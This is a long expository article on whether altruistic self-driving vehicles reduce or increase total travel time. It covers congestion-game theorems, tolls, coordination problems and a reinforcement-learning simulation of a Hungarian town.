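Hill and Brown's main theorem covers more networks and allows polynomial delay functions of any degree without negative coefficients. It has three conditions:

- The network is series-parallel.
- Altruists and selfish drivers may use the same routes.
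- The network is Braess-resistant, meaning that every possible route through it is open.

Under these conditions, adding altruists never raises total travel time, whatever their share already is.

To see why, suppose a small fraction of the altruists become selfish. Hill and Brown show that traffic then falls or stays the same on the routes altruists were using, and rises or stays the same on the routes selfish drivers were using. The altruists could choose any route and were using those with the lowest marginal cost. Traffic has therefore moved to routes with marginal costs at least as high, so the total cost cannot have fallen. The argument fails in the three-road example because the altruists cannot reach road 3, which has a marginal cost of only 1.

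The theorem does not guarantee an improvement. If the altruists in that example could use road 3, they would take it, the selfish drivers would fill road 2, and the total would be 2, the same as without altruism.

In some networks altruists have no effect. Yi and Wei show this for networks where all routes take the same time when empty and every road's delay function has the form kxⁿ + b with the same exponent n. The marginal cost of a route is then its empty time plus n + 1 times its congestion delay. Since the empty times are equal, altruists and selfish drivers rank the routes in the same order.

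### Real roads and restricted fleets

A motorway and an older road between the same two towns can meet Hill and Brown's conditions. So does the two-route bottleneck that Jamróz and colleagues simulated, where fleets that counted everyone's time equally reduced the average travel time. A city street grid does not meet them, because two parallel avenues with a cross street between them have the shape of Braess's network. Cities also have many origins and destinations, while the theorem assumes one of each.

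Equal access is also a hard condition to meet. An operator may keep its vehicles off roads it has not mapped, or a city may license them only for certain districts. Many navigation systems and traffic simulators also limit each vehicle to a short list of routes, and a list that leaves out one combination of roads has the same effect as the banned turn in the five-road example.

Altruistic vehicles do not always cause harm when a network fails the conditions. Yi and Wei illustrate this with two versions of a network made up of Braess's network and a direct road from start to destination. Every vehicle may use any route. In the first version, the travel time on the direct road is 11 + 7x, where x is the share of traffic on it. Altruistic vehicles reduce total travel time overall, and when all vehicles are altruistic, it is about 6% lower than when all are selfish.

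In the second version, the direct road takes 18.3 + x, and total travel time rises as the altruists' share grows from zero to about 5%. If the times are in minutes, every trip takes 13.9 minutes when all drivers are selfish, so an altruist who takes the direct road loses 4.41 minutes. The marginal costs indicate that this choice will save the other drivers a total of about 4.9 minutes, but they save only 4.38 once the selfish drivers have adjusted their routes. The altruist loses slightly more time than the others save, so total travel time increases, though by less than 0.1% at most.

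Yi and Wei give a test for networks with linear delay functions. Under some technical conditions, the first few altruists increase total travel time if they lose more time than the other drivers save after adjusting their routes. A designer who knows the network can check this in advance.

The gap between user equilibrium and system optimum is small in real cities, which limits how much altruists can improve traffic but doesn't limit the harm they can do. Selfish traffic was already optimal in both of Hill and Brown's original examples, yet altruists raised total travel time by 50% in one (with d = 1) and by 25% in the other.

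Some evidence suggests that altruism is less harmful on more realistic networks. Sekar and colleagues simulated through traffic and drivers looking for parking on realistic city layouts. Total costs fell when the parking drivers overestimated congestion, even though the two groups perceived it differently. This supports the view that the harmful networks are unusual, but parking is a special case, and a few simulations cannot establish how common such networks are. The theory is also incomplete, because Sekar and colleagues' general limit on the price of anarchy for networks with linear delays becomes infinite, and so provides no guarantee, when selfish drivers are mixed with full marginal-cost altruists.

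Harmful equilibria might also be too unstable to last. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, studied large populations whose members either cooperate or defect. In one example, selfish players all defect and receive 20 points each. If everyone cooperated, each would receive 21, but the average falls to a minimum of about 16 when 47% cooperate. Altruists choose the strategy that raises the average payoff, so they can settle at this minimum, where a tiny change in the share of cooperators has almost no effect on the average. If slightly more players cooperated, though, all the altruists would want to cooperate, and the population would move away from the minimum.

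Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can do harm in these games only if the average payoff is a convex function of the share who cooperate, as it is when it has such a dip. For traffic on two parallel roads, the average payoff is concave, because total travel time is convex and drivers want it low, so the road examples work differently. In the versions without ties, every driver strictly prefers their current route, and a small disturbance would not make them switch.

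### Congestion tolls that some drivers ignore

Marginal-cost tolls, which charge drivers for the delay they cause others, have the same problem. A driver who trades off money against time at the intended rate behaves like a marginal-cost altruist, while one who ignores the toll behaves selfishly. A population in which only some drivers respond to the toll is therefore equivalent to a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers.

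*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) uses nearly the same network as Hill and Brown's second example, with Braess's instant link in place of the banned turn. A marginal-cost toll that half the drivers ignore raises the total from 4 to 5. The drivers who respond to the toll take the three-hour road, and the others zigzag across the link.

A better formula for the toll cannot solve the problem. Brown and Marden consider every toll that can be calculated one road at a time, from that road's delay function and current traffic, without knowledge of the rest of the network. They prove that if drivers' sensitivity to tolls varies enough, any such toll that improves the price of anarchy makes traffic worse on some network. The same limit applies to vehicles whose software adds a penalty to each road in this way. To be sure of not making traffic worse, a designer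 needs to know more about the network or the other drivers.

Safe tolls do exist on parallel roads and on groups of parallel roads joined end to end. A scaled marginal-cost toll is safe there if and only if the most sensitive drivers count the delay they cause at no more than its full value. The equivalent condition for vehicles is that none has a β above 1. A β of 1 is safe on these roads however many drivers are selfish.

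### How altruistic should the vehicles be?

A designer who does not know the network, or how many other vehicles will be altruistic, can reduce the risk by choosing a β below 1. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps* takes this approach for a single merge, calculating the level of altruism that minimises the worst-case delay when vehicles are uncertain how much they delay others.

For whole networks, the 2023 calculation by Hill and Brown, in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, weighs two risks. The first is that only half the vehicles are autonomous and their altruism backfires. On series-parallel networks with delay functions of degree d, the perversity index is then 1 + βd/2, which grows with β. The second is that every vehicle is autonomous but too selfish to bring traffic close to the optimum. The price of anarchy in that case is

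1 / (1 + βd − d × ((1 + βd)/(1 + d))^(1 + 1/d))

which falls to 1 as β rises to 1. Hill and Brown choose the β at which the two are equal, because any other value would make one of them larger.

| Degree of delay function | Chosen β | Worst ratio at chosen β | Worst ratio at β = 0 | Worst ratio at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 3.00 |

So a vehicle that weights other drivers' delay between a fifth and a third as heavily as its own avoids most of the harm full altruism could cause and keeps much of the benefit. In Ingolstadt, Psarou and colleagues also got their best results with a low weight, β = 0.1. This agreement may be a coincidence, because their vehicles had to learn their routes on simulated streets and the calculation leaves out learning.

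The compromise is unproven at high adoption. With β = 1, harm peaks when half the traffic is altruistic, but Hill and Brown did not show that this holds for lower values. When altruists are in the majority, Hill and Brown's upper limit on the perversity index is 1 + (βd × the altruists' share), which keeps rising as adoption passes 50%. At 80% adoption and d = 4, the chosen β of 0.22 gives a limit of about 1.7 instead of 1.43. It is not known whether any network reaches that limit.

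## When every vehicle is altruistic and traffic still gets stuck

In Hill and Brown's examples, selfish drivers caused the harm by taking road space that altruists gave up. But traffic can also get stuck in a slow pattern when every vehicle is a marginal-cost altruist. The theorem that such drivers reach the system optimum assumes that each is a negligible part of the traffic. Real cars are indivisible, and where only a few meet, one car's choice can change the others' travel times a lot. Then it may be that no altruist can lower the total travel time alone, even though two could by switching routes together.

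### Two cars that swap roads

Driving down road A or road B takes one minute for each car on that road. Car 1 starts at A and car 2 starts at B. Either car can use the other road, but reaching it takes an extra 1.5 minutes. Both cars are altruistic, so each chooses the road that gives the lowest total travel time for the two cars.

If each car uses its home road, each trip takes 1 minute and the total is 2. If both have taken the detour, each trip takes 2.5 minutes and the total is 5. If car 1 alone then returns to A, where car 2 is, car 1 takes 2 minutes and car 2 takes 3.5, so the total rises to 5.5. Car 1 therefore stays on B, and car 2 stays on A for the same reason.

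| Total travel time (minutes) | Car 2 on its home road | Car 2 on a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 on its home road | 2 | 5.5 |
| Car 1 on a detour | 5.5 | 5 |

Selfish cars would not get stuck. Car 1 would return to A because its trip would take 2 minutes there, compared with 2.5 on B. Car 2, now facing a trip of 3.5 minutes on A, would return to B and arrive in 1 minute. The total travel time would fall to 2 minutes.

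A pattern is stable if no car can better meet its own objective by changing only its own route. Selfish cars have one stable pattern here, which is the system optimum. Altruistic cars have that pattern and a second, which takes two and a half times as long. Partial altruism is enough to keep cars in the slower pattern. If car 1 alone returns from its detour, it saves half a minute but delays car 2 by a minute, so the detours are stable whenever β, the weight on the other car's time, is at least 0.5.

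A wrong turn could lead altruists into this position. If car 1 strays onto B while car 2 is there, the total is 5.5, and car 2 can cut it to 5 by moving to A. A selfish car 2 would stay on B, and car 1 would return to A. Another random move can free the altruists, because if either car accidentally returns to its original road, the other's best choice is to return too.

### Why the size of a car matters

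Suppose each car is a stream of traffic that can divide. Both streams are on their detours, and a share ε of the first stream returns to road A. Road A then carries 1 + ε and road B carries 1 − ε, so total travel time changes by

(1 + ε)² + (1 − ε)² − 2 − 1.5ε = 2ε² − 1.5ε

The saved detours are proportional to ε, while the extra crowding grows with ε². If a tenth of the stream returns, the total falls by 0.13 minutes. If all of it returns, the total rises by half a minute, as it did with the whole car. Altruists who are each a negligible part of the stream would therefore start returning, and traffic would no longer be stuck.

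The effect also weakens quickly as the number of cars grows. With n cars at each starting point, and each road taking x/n minutes when it carries x cars, a trip on the home road still takes 1 minute at the optimum. If all the cars have swapped roads and one returns, total travel time changes by 2/n − 1.5 minutes. With two cars on each side, that saves half a minute. The swap is stable only if the detour takes at most 2/n minutes, so the total can be at most 1 + 2/n times the optimum. This limit is 3 times the optimum with one car on each side, 1.2 times with ten and 1.02 times with a hundred.

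This trap is therefore a greater risk on a narrow street or in a small car park than on a motorway. It could also affect fleets that an operator moves as a block, since the whole fleet then acts like one large car. Operators that can divide their fleets between routes avoid the problem, at least when delay functions are linear. *Internalization of social cost in congestion games* proves that, in that case, more altruism, up to β = 1, never raises total travel time at equilibrium. In one of its examples, three operators each choose how to split their traffic between a short route and a longer one. Total travel time is 9.69 when they are selfish and falls to the optimum of 9 once β reaches one third.

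### The worst case with whole cars

Game theorists call a model with indivisible drivers an atomic congestion game. The price of anarchy is higher in these games than in the fluid model, even for selfish drivers. With linear delay functions it is 5/2 instead of 4/3.

Altruism raises it further. Chen and colleagues report a theorem by Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) for players who all have the same β between 0 and 1. The price of anarchy is

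(5 + 4β) / (2 + β)

which rises from 5/2 to 3. The picture is different if each driver uses a single road and all drivers choose from the same set of roads, or if drivers are negligibly small:

| Weight on others' time (β) | Whole cars, any routes | Whole cars, one road each from the same set | Negligibly small drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

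The limit of 3 for full altruists has a short proof. Take roads whose travel time equals the number of cars on them. Let x be the number of cars on a road in a stable pattern and y the number at the system optimum. The road contributes x² to total travel time, so removing a car saves 2x − 1 and adding one costs 2x + 1. No altruist can lower the total by switching to its optimal route. For each car, then, the savings from leaving its current roads are no larger than the costs of joining its optimal ones. Adding this up over all cars gives

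Σ x(2x − 1) ≤ Σ y(2x + 1)

which rearranges to

Σ x² ≤ Σ (y(2x + 1) + x − x²)

For whole numbers x and y, each term on the right is at most 3y². The total in the stable pattern is therefore at most three times the optimum. The same steps work for any linear delay function ax + b with nonnegative a and b.

The two cars reach this limit if the detour takes 2 minutes instead of 1.5. Their total travel time is then 6 minutes when both detour, compared with an optimum of 2, and it stays at 6 if only one car switches back.

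Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to altruists' concern for other drivers. Changing routes can slow down many other drivers, which gives an altruist more reasons not to change. Altruists therefore accept more traffic patterns as stable, including some bad ones and some good ones that selfish drivers would abandon. The system optimum is always stable for full altruists, because no change can improve it. With linear delays, the best stable pattern takes at most 2/(1 + β) times the optimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as β rises from 0 to 1. Altruism thus improves the best case but worsens the worst case, and the theory does not determine which stable pattern the cars will reach.

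The worst cases for selfish drivers and for altruists may again be on different networks, but *Internalization of social cost* gives an example in which altruism makes a worse pattern stable within a single game. Two players each use either facility 1 or any two of facilities 2, 3 and 4. The lowest possible total cost is 15. In another pattern, one player uses facility 1 at a cost of 10, while the other uses facilities 3 and 4 at a cost of 6. The first player could save 1.5 by switching to facilities 2 and 3, but that would raise the second player's cost by 2. Once β reaches 0.75, the first player has no reason to switch, so this pattern is stable even though its total cost is 16.

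### When one move at a time is enough

Altruists who each pick one road from the same set cannot get stuck in a suboptimal traffic pattern if the marginal cost of each road never falls as cars join it. In a suboptimal pattern, some road has more cars than at the optimum and another has fewer. Moving one car from the first to the second brings the pattern closer to the optimum without raising the total. Repeating such moves reaches the optimum, so at least one of them must lower the total. Because marginal costs never fall as cars join, some car can make a helpful move without waiting for another to go first.

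The benefit grows as the share of altruists rises. Chen and colleagues prove that with linear delays, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2a)/(3 − a) when a share a of drivers are full altruists and the rest are selfish. This bound falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the drivers are altruists, and to 1 when all of them are.

This result depends on each driver settling on one road. Suppose ten cars each choose at random among ten identical roads, and each road's travel time in minutes equals the number of cars on it. Their expected total travel time is 19 minutes, compared with 10 if they take one road each. Each driver expects every road to be equally crowded, so neither a selfish driver nor an altruist gains by picking a particular one. Chen and colleagues show that such random choice can be an equilibrium at any level of altruism, with a total travel time that approaches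 twice the optimum as the numbers of cars and roads grow.

Drivers must also have the same roads to choose from. Hoefer and Skopalik (2013), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with three cars. Car 1 can use road 1 or 2, while cars 2 and 3 can use road 2 or 3. A trip on road 1 or 2 takes 8 minutes for each car on that road, and a trip on road 3 takes 4 minutes for each car on it. Suppose car 1 is on road 2 and the others share road 3. Every trip takes 8 minutes, for a total of 24. (The paper prints 32, but its delay functions give 24.) The optimum is 20, with one car on each road. Car 2 could lower the total by moving to road 2, but only if car 1 left first. Car 1 has no reason to leave, since moving would not change the total by itself. The cars can get stuck even without this tie. If road 1 takes 9 minutes per car, car 1 strictly prefers to stay, and the total remains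 24 although 21 is possible.

For longer routes, whether full altruists always reach the optimum depends on the shape of the network. *Internalization of social cost* considers cars that share a start, a destination and a set of routes, on roads where marginal cost never falls as traffic grows. In this setting, full altruists always reach the optimum on networks built only by joining parts side by side and adding single roads at either end. The same is true of Braess's network, and of any of these networks joined end to end.

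Altruistic cars can get stuck in an inefficient traffic pattern on some series-parallel networks, even though Hill and Brown's theorem guarantees that altruists do no harm there when drivers are negligibly small and every route is open. One example uses the layout of Hill and Brown's five-road network without the banned turn. Roads 1 and 4 take x² minutes when they carry x cars, roads 2 and 3 take 3x, and the direct road takes 5x. One car uses roads 1 and 3, the other uses roads 2 and 4, and each needs 4 minutes. Their total travel time would fall from 8 minutes to 7 if the first car took roads 1 and 4 and the second took the direct road. But the total rises to 12 if only the first car changes and to 9 if only the second does, so neither changes alone. Selfish cars can get stuck in this pattern too, so altruism doesn't cause the problem here, but it doesn't fix it either.

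### Mixtures that never settle

A population of full altruists always has a stable pattern. Each helpful switch lowers total travel time, and there are only finitely many patterns, so the switching has to stop. The same kind of argument works whenever everyone has the same β, but it uses a mixture of the selfish and altruistic measures instead of total travel time. When altruists and selfish drivers mix, there may be no stable pattern.

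Hoefer and Skopalik show this with three selfish drivers, one altruist and two identical roads. A road takes 4 minutes with one car, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four. With two cars on each road, the total travel time is 32 minutes. A split of three and one would lower it to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31, so the altruist moves to the other road. That road now takes 9 minutes, and a selfish driver there can save a minute by switching to the emptier one. Each road then has two cars again, so the altruist moves again and the cycle repeats. Putting all four cars on one road isn't stable either, because a selfish driver would switch to the empty road and take 4 minutes instead of 11.

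The cycle occurs because the second car on a road adds more delay than the third. The second car adds 12 minutes to the road's total, raising it from 4 to 16, while the third adds only 11, raising it to 27. An altruist may therefore prefer the busier road. With convex delay functions this cannot happen, and a stable pattern always exists if each driver uses one road.

On networks where routes combine several roads, convex delays do not guarantee a stable pattern. Hoefer and Skopalik construct a network with quadratic delays in which an altruist and a selfish driver keep changing routes in response to each other forever. Deciding whether a given network of this kind has a stable pattern is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for all large cases. With linear delays, a stable pattern exists on every network and for every mixture of altruism levels between 0 and 1. Cars then always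 reach one if they switch routes one at a time and only when switching improves their own objective, although this may take a very large number of switches.

### Mutual altruism outside traffic

Economists and sociologists studied how altruists can make each other worse off long before anyone applied the idea to cars. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) criticise the view that altruism either increases the benefits of group interactions or improves how families share resources. Their main argument is that an altruist who cannot refuse to help is easy to exploit, and may do something undesirable now to discourage exploitation later. For instance, a parent who would always rescue a spendthrift child might lock savings away where neither of them can use the money. Bernheim and Stark also argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may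 be extremely reluctant to punish somebody who breaks one.

The sociologist Heckathorn (1996) describes a different problem, the altruist's dilemma, which he derives from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people can each pay 3 to give the other 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, but both gain 2 if both pay. If the gift is only 2, each loses 1 when both pay and nobody loses anything when neither pays. The ranking of these two outcomes has reversed, so selfish behaviour now gives the pair the better result. People who think only of what the other receives will still pay, and both end up worse off.

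The two cars face a coordination problem. They count all time equally and agree on which pattern is best, but they have no way to reach it together. Neither of the earlier mechanisms traps them, because they do not anticipate exploitation or overvalue each other's time. Somebody who counted both people equally would refuse to give up 3 for the other to gain 2, so the altruist's dilemma needs a β above 1.5. The dilemma resembles the others-only objective, under which every driver takes a slow road to spare the rest.

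### What coordination requires

Self-driving cars can exchange messages, so the two cars could agree to go home. Neither has a reason to send false information, because both have the same objective. They also don't need to punish a car that breaks the agreement, because once both are home, leaving would only raise the total. But each car needs the other's starting point and route, and has to rely on the other to move too. If car 1 goes first, the total is 5.5 until car 2 follows, so a car that judges each move by its immediate effect will not go first.

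Persuading more drivers to be altruistic is no substitute for this. Hoefer and Skopalik consider an institution that can turn selfish drivers into altruists. If it converts enough drivers, the optimum becomes stable. But however many it converts, even all of them, some stable traffic patterns may still be suboptimal.

In larger networks, someone must also find the better pattern. A central operator that controlled every car could assign the routes directly, but finding the best assignment for indivisible cars is computationally hard. Hoefer and Skopalik give an efficient method for the case where every driver picks one road from the same set.

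Bilò and Vinci (2024), in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, study a lighter form of coordination for linear delays. A central algorithm, or the players themselves, publicly announces a route for each player, and nobody has to follow it. Each player then minimises

(1 − θ) × own delay + θ × extra delay caused to the others' announced routes

If the announced plan is the system optimum and θ = 1/2, so that the two terms count equally, every stable pattern is optimal.

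In the two-car example, the plan assigns each car to its home road, A for car 1 and B for car 2. Suppose both have taken the detour. Car 1 spends 2.5 minutes and adds 1 minute to road B, car 2's announced road, so it counts a total of 3.5 minutes. On road A, it would spend 2 minutes and add nothing to car 2's announced trip. Car 1 therefore returns to road A, and car 2 then returns to road B. The announcement gets both cars off the detour because car 1 no longer counts the delay it would cause car 2 on road A, where car 2 is not supposed to be.

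The guarantee depends on the announced routes, so if they take 10% longer in total than the optimum, stable patterns may too. When the weight θ exceeds 5/7, a minute of delay to the announced routes counts more than 2.5 times as much as a minute of the player's own, and the worst case is worse than with selfish players. When a player's own delay has no weight, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. The result also assumes that every player takes the announced routes into account, which human drivers sharing the road might not do.

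## A simulated town where altruistic vehicles raised average travel time

On real streets, altruistic vehicles would have to learn how their routes affect other drivers, which the theoretical examples treat as known. In work first presented at a reinforcement learning workshop in 2024, Akman and colleagues simulated vehicles that learn by trial and error in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Vehicles rewarded for lowering everyone's average travel time raised it by 7%, while selfish vehicles on the same streets lowered it by 1%.

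### The town and its drivers

Each of 1,200 drivers makes one trip a day, from one of two starting points to one of two destinations, and can choose among three routes. Departures fall within a single hour and cluster around the middle of it, so queues build up. Each driver's starting point, destination and departure time are set randomly once and stay the same every day. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that models individual cars, calculates how long each trip takes.

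The trips are short, but the wrong route can take several times as long as the right one. These are the travel times in minutes on empty streets:

| Trip | Route 0 | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin 0 to destination 0 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 3.22 |
| Origin 0 to destination 1 | 0.78 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| Origin 1 to destination 0 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.88 |
| Origin 1 to destination 1 | 1.91 | 3.02 | 1.99 |

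The simulation covers 6,000 days in three phases. For the first 1,000 days, all the drivers are human and learn from their own trips. Then autonomous vehicles replace 377 randomly chosen drivers and train for 3,000 days while the other 823 drivers stop learning. In the last 2,000 days, the vehicles and the human drivers both learn, adapting to one another.

Human drivers favour routes they expect to be quick, but they choose partly at random, and some are more consistent than others. If the model measures time in minutes, a driver of middling consistency who expects one route to take 4 minutes and another 6 will pick the quicker one 73% of the time. The human traffic is therefore not at a true user equilibrium, and vehicles that choose the quicker route more reliably can save time.

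Each vehicle's neural network has about 4,500 adjustable numbers and learns only from that vehicle's trips. The vehicles do not communicate. Before choosing a route, a vehicle receives six numbers that summarise how many autonomous vehicles and how many human drivers on the same trip took each of the three routes in the past five minutes. Recent departures count for more.

### Six rewards, four of them nearly the same

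Akman and colleagues gave the vehicles one of six behaviours at a time. Each behaviour is a set of weights in the formula

φ₁ × own time + φ₂ × own group's average + φ₃ × other group's average + φ₄ × everyone's average

The groups are the autonomous vehicles and the human drivers. The autonomous vehicles learn to minimize the result, so a negative weight on a group rewards them for slowing that group down.

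| Behaviour | Own time (φ₁) | Own group (φ₂) | Other group (φ₃) | Everyone (φ₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collaborative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unlike the altruistic fleet that Jamróz and colleagues simulated, these altruists do count their own delay, as part of everyone's average.

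The averages in each vehicle's reward include only drivers who leave up to five minutes before or after that vehicle. This group would be about 200 drivers if departures were evenly spread, and it is larger at the peak.

Later software from the same research project, COeXISTENCE, averages over even fewer drivers. *Source code for routerl.environment.agent* limits "everyone" to drivers with the same starting point and destination who leave within the time window. But *Medium-Sized Network*, COeXISTENCE's tutorial for that software, describes the term as the average for all drivers in the network. Akman and colleagues do not mention the narrower rule when they describe the Csömör reward. If it did apply there, an altruistic vehicle's reward left out any delay it caused to drivers on the other three trips, although their routes meet at important junctions.

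Four of the six behaviours give the vehicle's own time a positive weight, and Akman and colleagues call these "self-serving". In practice, the study compares four slightly different versions of a selfish vehicle with altruistic and malicious ones. With 200 drivers in the window, a social vehicle counts a minute of another driver's time as about 0.005 of a minute of its own, a collaborative vehicle as about 0.016, and a competitive one as about −0.004.

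### Results

To measure the effect of each behaviour, Akman and colleagues compared the last 100 days of the simulation with the last 100 days before the vehicles arrived. They ran each case three times and averaged the results. The behaviours run from best to worst for the town as a whole, and a plus sign means longer trips:

| Behaviour | Autonomous vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
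| Selfish | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Competitive | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Social | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Collaborative | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Altruistic | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Malicious | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

The last column follows from the other two. Autonomous vehicles make up 377 of the 1,200 drivers, or 31.4%. With altruistic vehicles, the change for everyone is therefore

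0.314 × 23.06% − 0.686 × 0.27% = 7.06%

If every trip had taken 100 seconds before the autonomous vehicles arrived, the altruistic vehicles would have lost a combined 377 × 23.06 = 8,694 seconds a day, and the human drivers would have saved 823 × 0.27 = 222 seconds. The altruistic vehicles would therefore have lost about 39 seconds for every second that human drivers saved. Selfish vehicles would have saved about 3 seconds for every second that human drivers lost.

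Akman and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages. But the four self-serving cases are nearly repeats of the same experiment, and their results for everyone lie within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The 7% increase is far outside that range, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even if altruistic runs vary more. The human drivers' saving of 0.27% is much less certain, so the figure of 39 is only a rough estimate.

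### Selfish vehicles did better on the altruists' own objective

The average trip took 8% longer with altruistic vehicles than with selfish ones, even though only the altruistic vehicles were rewarded for minimising average travel time. Both kinds of vehicle had the same routes to choose from, the same information and the same kind of neural network. The altruistic vehicles would have earned a higher reward as a group if they had taken the routes that the selfish vehicles took.

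The five-minute window does not undermine this inference. Akman and colleagues chose at random which vehicles would be autonomous, so autonomous vehicles make up roughly the same share of traffic throughout the hour. Each driver's time therefore counts about equally in the altruists' rewards, and the average of those rewards is close to the average for the whole town. The same is true if the rewards include only drivers on the same trip, as long as the share of autonomous vehicles is similar on all four trips.

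Deliberate sacrifice is therefore an implausible explanation, because losing 39 seconds to save someone else one second is a net loss for a vehicle that counts everyone's time equally.

The social vehicles' reward is the altruistic one with the vehicle's own travel time added and the weights halved. With these changes, average travel time fell by 0.87% instead of rising by 7.06%. This suggests that a vehicle's own travel time is useful to learn from, even when the aim is to shorten everyone's trips. It doesn't show that a little altruism helps, because social vehicles are nearly selfish and did slightly worse than fully selfish ones.

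### Did human drivers take the space?

When altruists leave a busy road, selfish drivers can fill it and cancel the benefit. Something like this happened in Csömör on the trip from origin 0 to destination 0. Akman and colleagues treat Route 0 as the best option in traffic, although Route 1 is quicker on empty streets. Self-serving vehicles crowded onto the best routes, and slightly more human drivers ended up on Route 2, the slowest. Altruistic vehicles used Route 0 less and also spread onto the worse routes. Some human drivers then moved from Routes 0 and 2 to Route 1.

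For the first 3,000 days of training, human drivers were not learning and could not respond to anything the vehicles did. An altruistic vehicle only had to find out which of three routes was best for everyone. Akman and colleagues plotted the average reward over the whole of training, and the altruistic behaviour improved the least steadily of the six. They do not give a number for the altruists' travel time at the end of the 3,000 days. That number would show how much of the loss came before human drivers could react.

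The five-minute window might also have contributed to the delay, but the routes the altruists chose for themselves are more likely to be the main cause. A vehicle's reward leaves out drivers who depart six minutes after it does, so it could delay them while saving time for those who leave when it does. If this were the main cause, human drivers should have had longer trips too, because they use the same streets at the same times. Instead, their trips became slightly shorter, and the altruists' trips accounted for nearly all the lost time.

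Leaving the quicker routes to other drivers may also have helped less than the theory of route choice suggests, because that theory assumes a car delays only the traffic on its own road. At the junction just before destination 0, cars on Route 2 have priority, and long queues can form on the roads that have to give way. Akman and colleagues use this to explain why malicious vehicles chose Route 2, the longest route, more often than other vehicles did. An altruist that took Route 2 to leave space elsewhere would lengthen its own trip and could also delay drivers on the quicker routes.

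### Stuck, or still ignorant?

Perhaps each altruist was already on the best route given where the others were, and only several changing routes together could have helped. Two altruistic cars can get stuck this way, but in the example with two roads the effect nearly vanishes with a hundred cars on each side. Csömör had 377 altruists, which makes this less likely there. It remains possible because the town's junctions do not follow the simple delay functions of the example.

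A direct test would be to take a day from the end of the simulation, move one altruist at a time to each of its two other routes while keeping everybody else's route fixed, and see whether its reward improves. For 377 vehicles this takes 754 simulated days, or a little over two hours, given that each full experiment of 6,000 days took about 18 hours. If many altruists could do better by switching, they had not learned the best route. Otherwise they were stuck, with hardly any able to gain by switching alone. Akman and colleagues do not report such a test.

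A later study did run one, on a toy network with two routes and 22 drivers, ten of them in autonomous vehicles. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten vehicles' routes. For selfish vehicles, only one was stable, with everyone on the shorter route, and it was also the system optimum. Selfish vehicles trained with deep Q-learning, the method used in Csömör, still missed it. After training, their trips averaged 64 seconds and human drivers' trips averaged 70. With a different reward, the same method brought these down to 57 and 51 seconds. Vehicles that learn separately can therefore miss the best pattern when there is no other stable pattern to get stuck in. (The network was designed to be awkward: cars on the shorter route have to give way to cars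 on the longer one.)

Failure to learn fits the Csömör results better than the other explanations. The altruists spread over poor routes, their rewards improved unsteadily, and the nearly selfish vehicles, which could learn from their own travel times, did well with the same learning method. An altruist's reward gives it much less information about its choice of route, because that choice barely changes an average over 200 drivers.

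The training schedule left little opportunity to correct early mistakes. On average, a vehicle made about 490 random choices in its first 3,000 days, mostly early on, when the other vehicles were also choosing almost at random. It stored only its last 256 trips for training, so it soon discarded those early experiments. By the end of the 3,000 days, the chance of a random choice had fallen to 0.24%, and a typical vehicle tried a random route about once in the remaining 2,000 days. An altruist that had settled on a slow route would probably stay on it unless its estimate for that route got worse. Selfish vehicles had the same schedule, but their reward fully reflected every minute they lost on a slow route.

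The malicious vehicles complicate this account, because they also had no term for their own travel time and had to learn from an average, that of the human drivers. They lengthened human trips by 5.43%. If the malicious and altruistic vehicles had both been choosing at random, human drivers would have fared the same in both cases. But human trips became slightly shorter with the altruistic vehicles, so at least one group learned something from its average. Blocking a junction may have been easier to learn than relieving one, or the altruistic vehicles may have learned only part of their task.

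Akman and colleagues write that the reward curve "hints at the difficulty of implementing such behavior" in their set-up, but they do not commit to a cause.

### Accurate predictions can lead to bad routes

One of the study's measurements seems to contradict the idea that the altruistic vehicles failed to learn. Training reduces the loss, the average squared difference between the rewards a network predicts and the actual ones. The loss for altruistic vehicles fell steadily to below 1. The loss for selfish vehicles was noisier but also ended below 1. Akman and colleagues describe learning in the altruistic, collaborative and social cases as more consistent and effective than in the others.

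A network can predict rewards well, and so have a low loss, without learning which route is best. Suppose an altruist can choose between two routes, and one makes its own trip two minutes longer without affecting anyone else. The average travel time across 200 drivers is 5.00 minutes if it takes the quick route and 5.01 if it takes the slow one. Other drivers' choices change the average by about 0.3 minutes from day to day. A network that predicts 5 minutes for both routes has a low loss, about 0.09, but the vehicle can't use those predictions to pick the quick route.

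A selfish vehicle with the same two routes might expect 4 minutes on one and 6 on the other, with times varying by about a minute from day to day. Its loss would be about 1, more than ten times as high, but it could still easily tell which route is better.

The loss is also a poor measure of the network's accuracy on routes a vehicle no longer takes. Late in training, almost all the stored trips are on routes the network already rates highest. If the network wrongly predicts that another route is slow, the vehicle stops taking that route and records no more errors there, so the mistake does not raise the loss.

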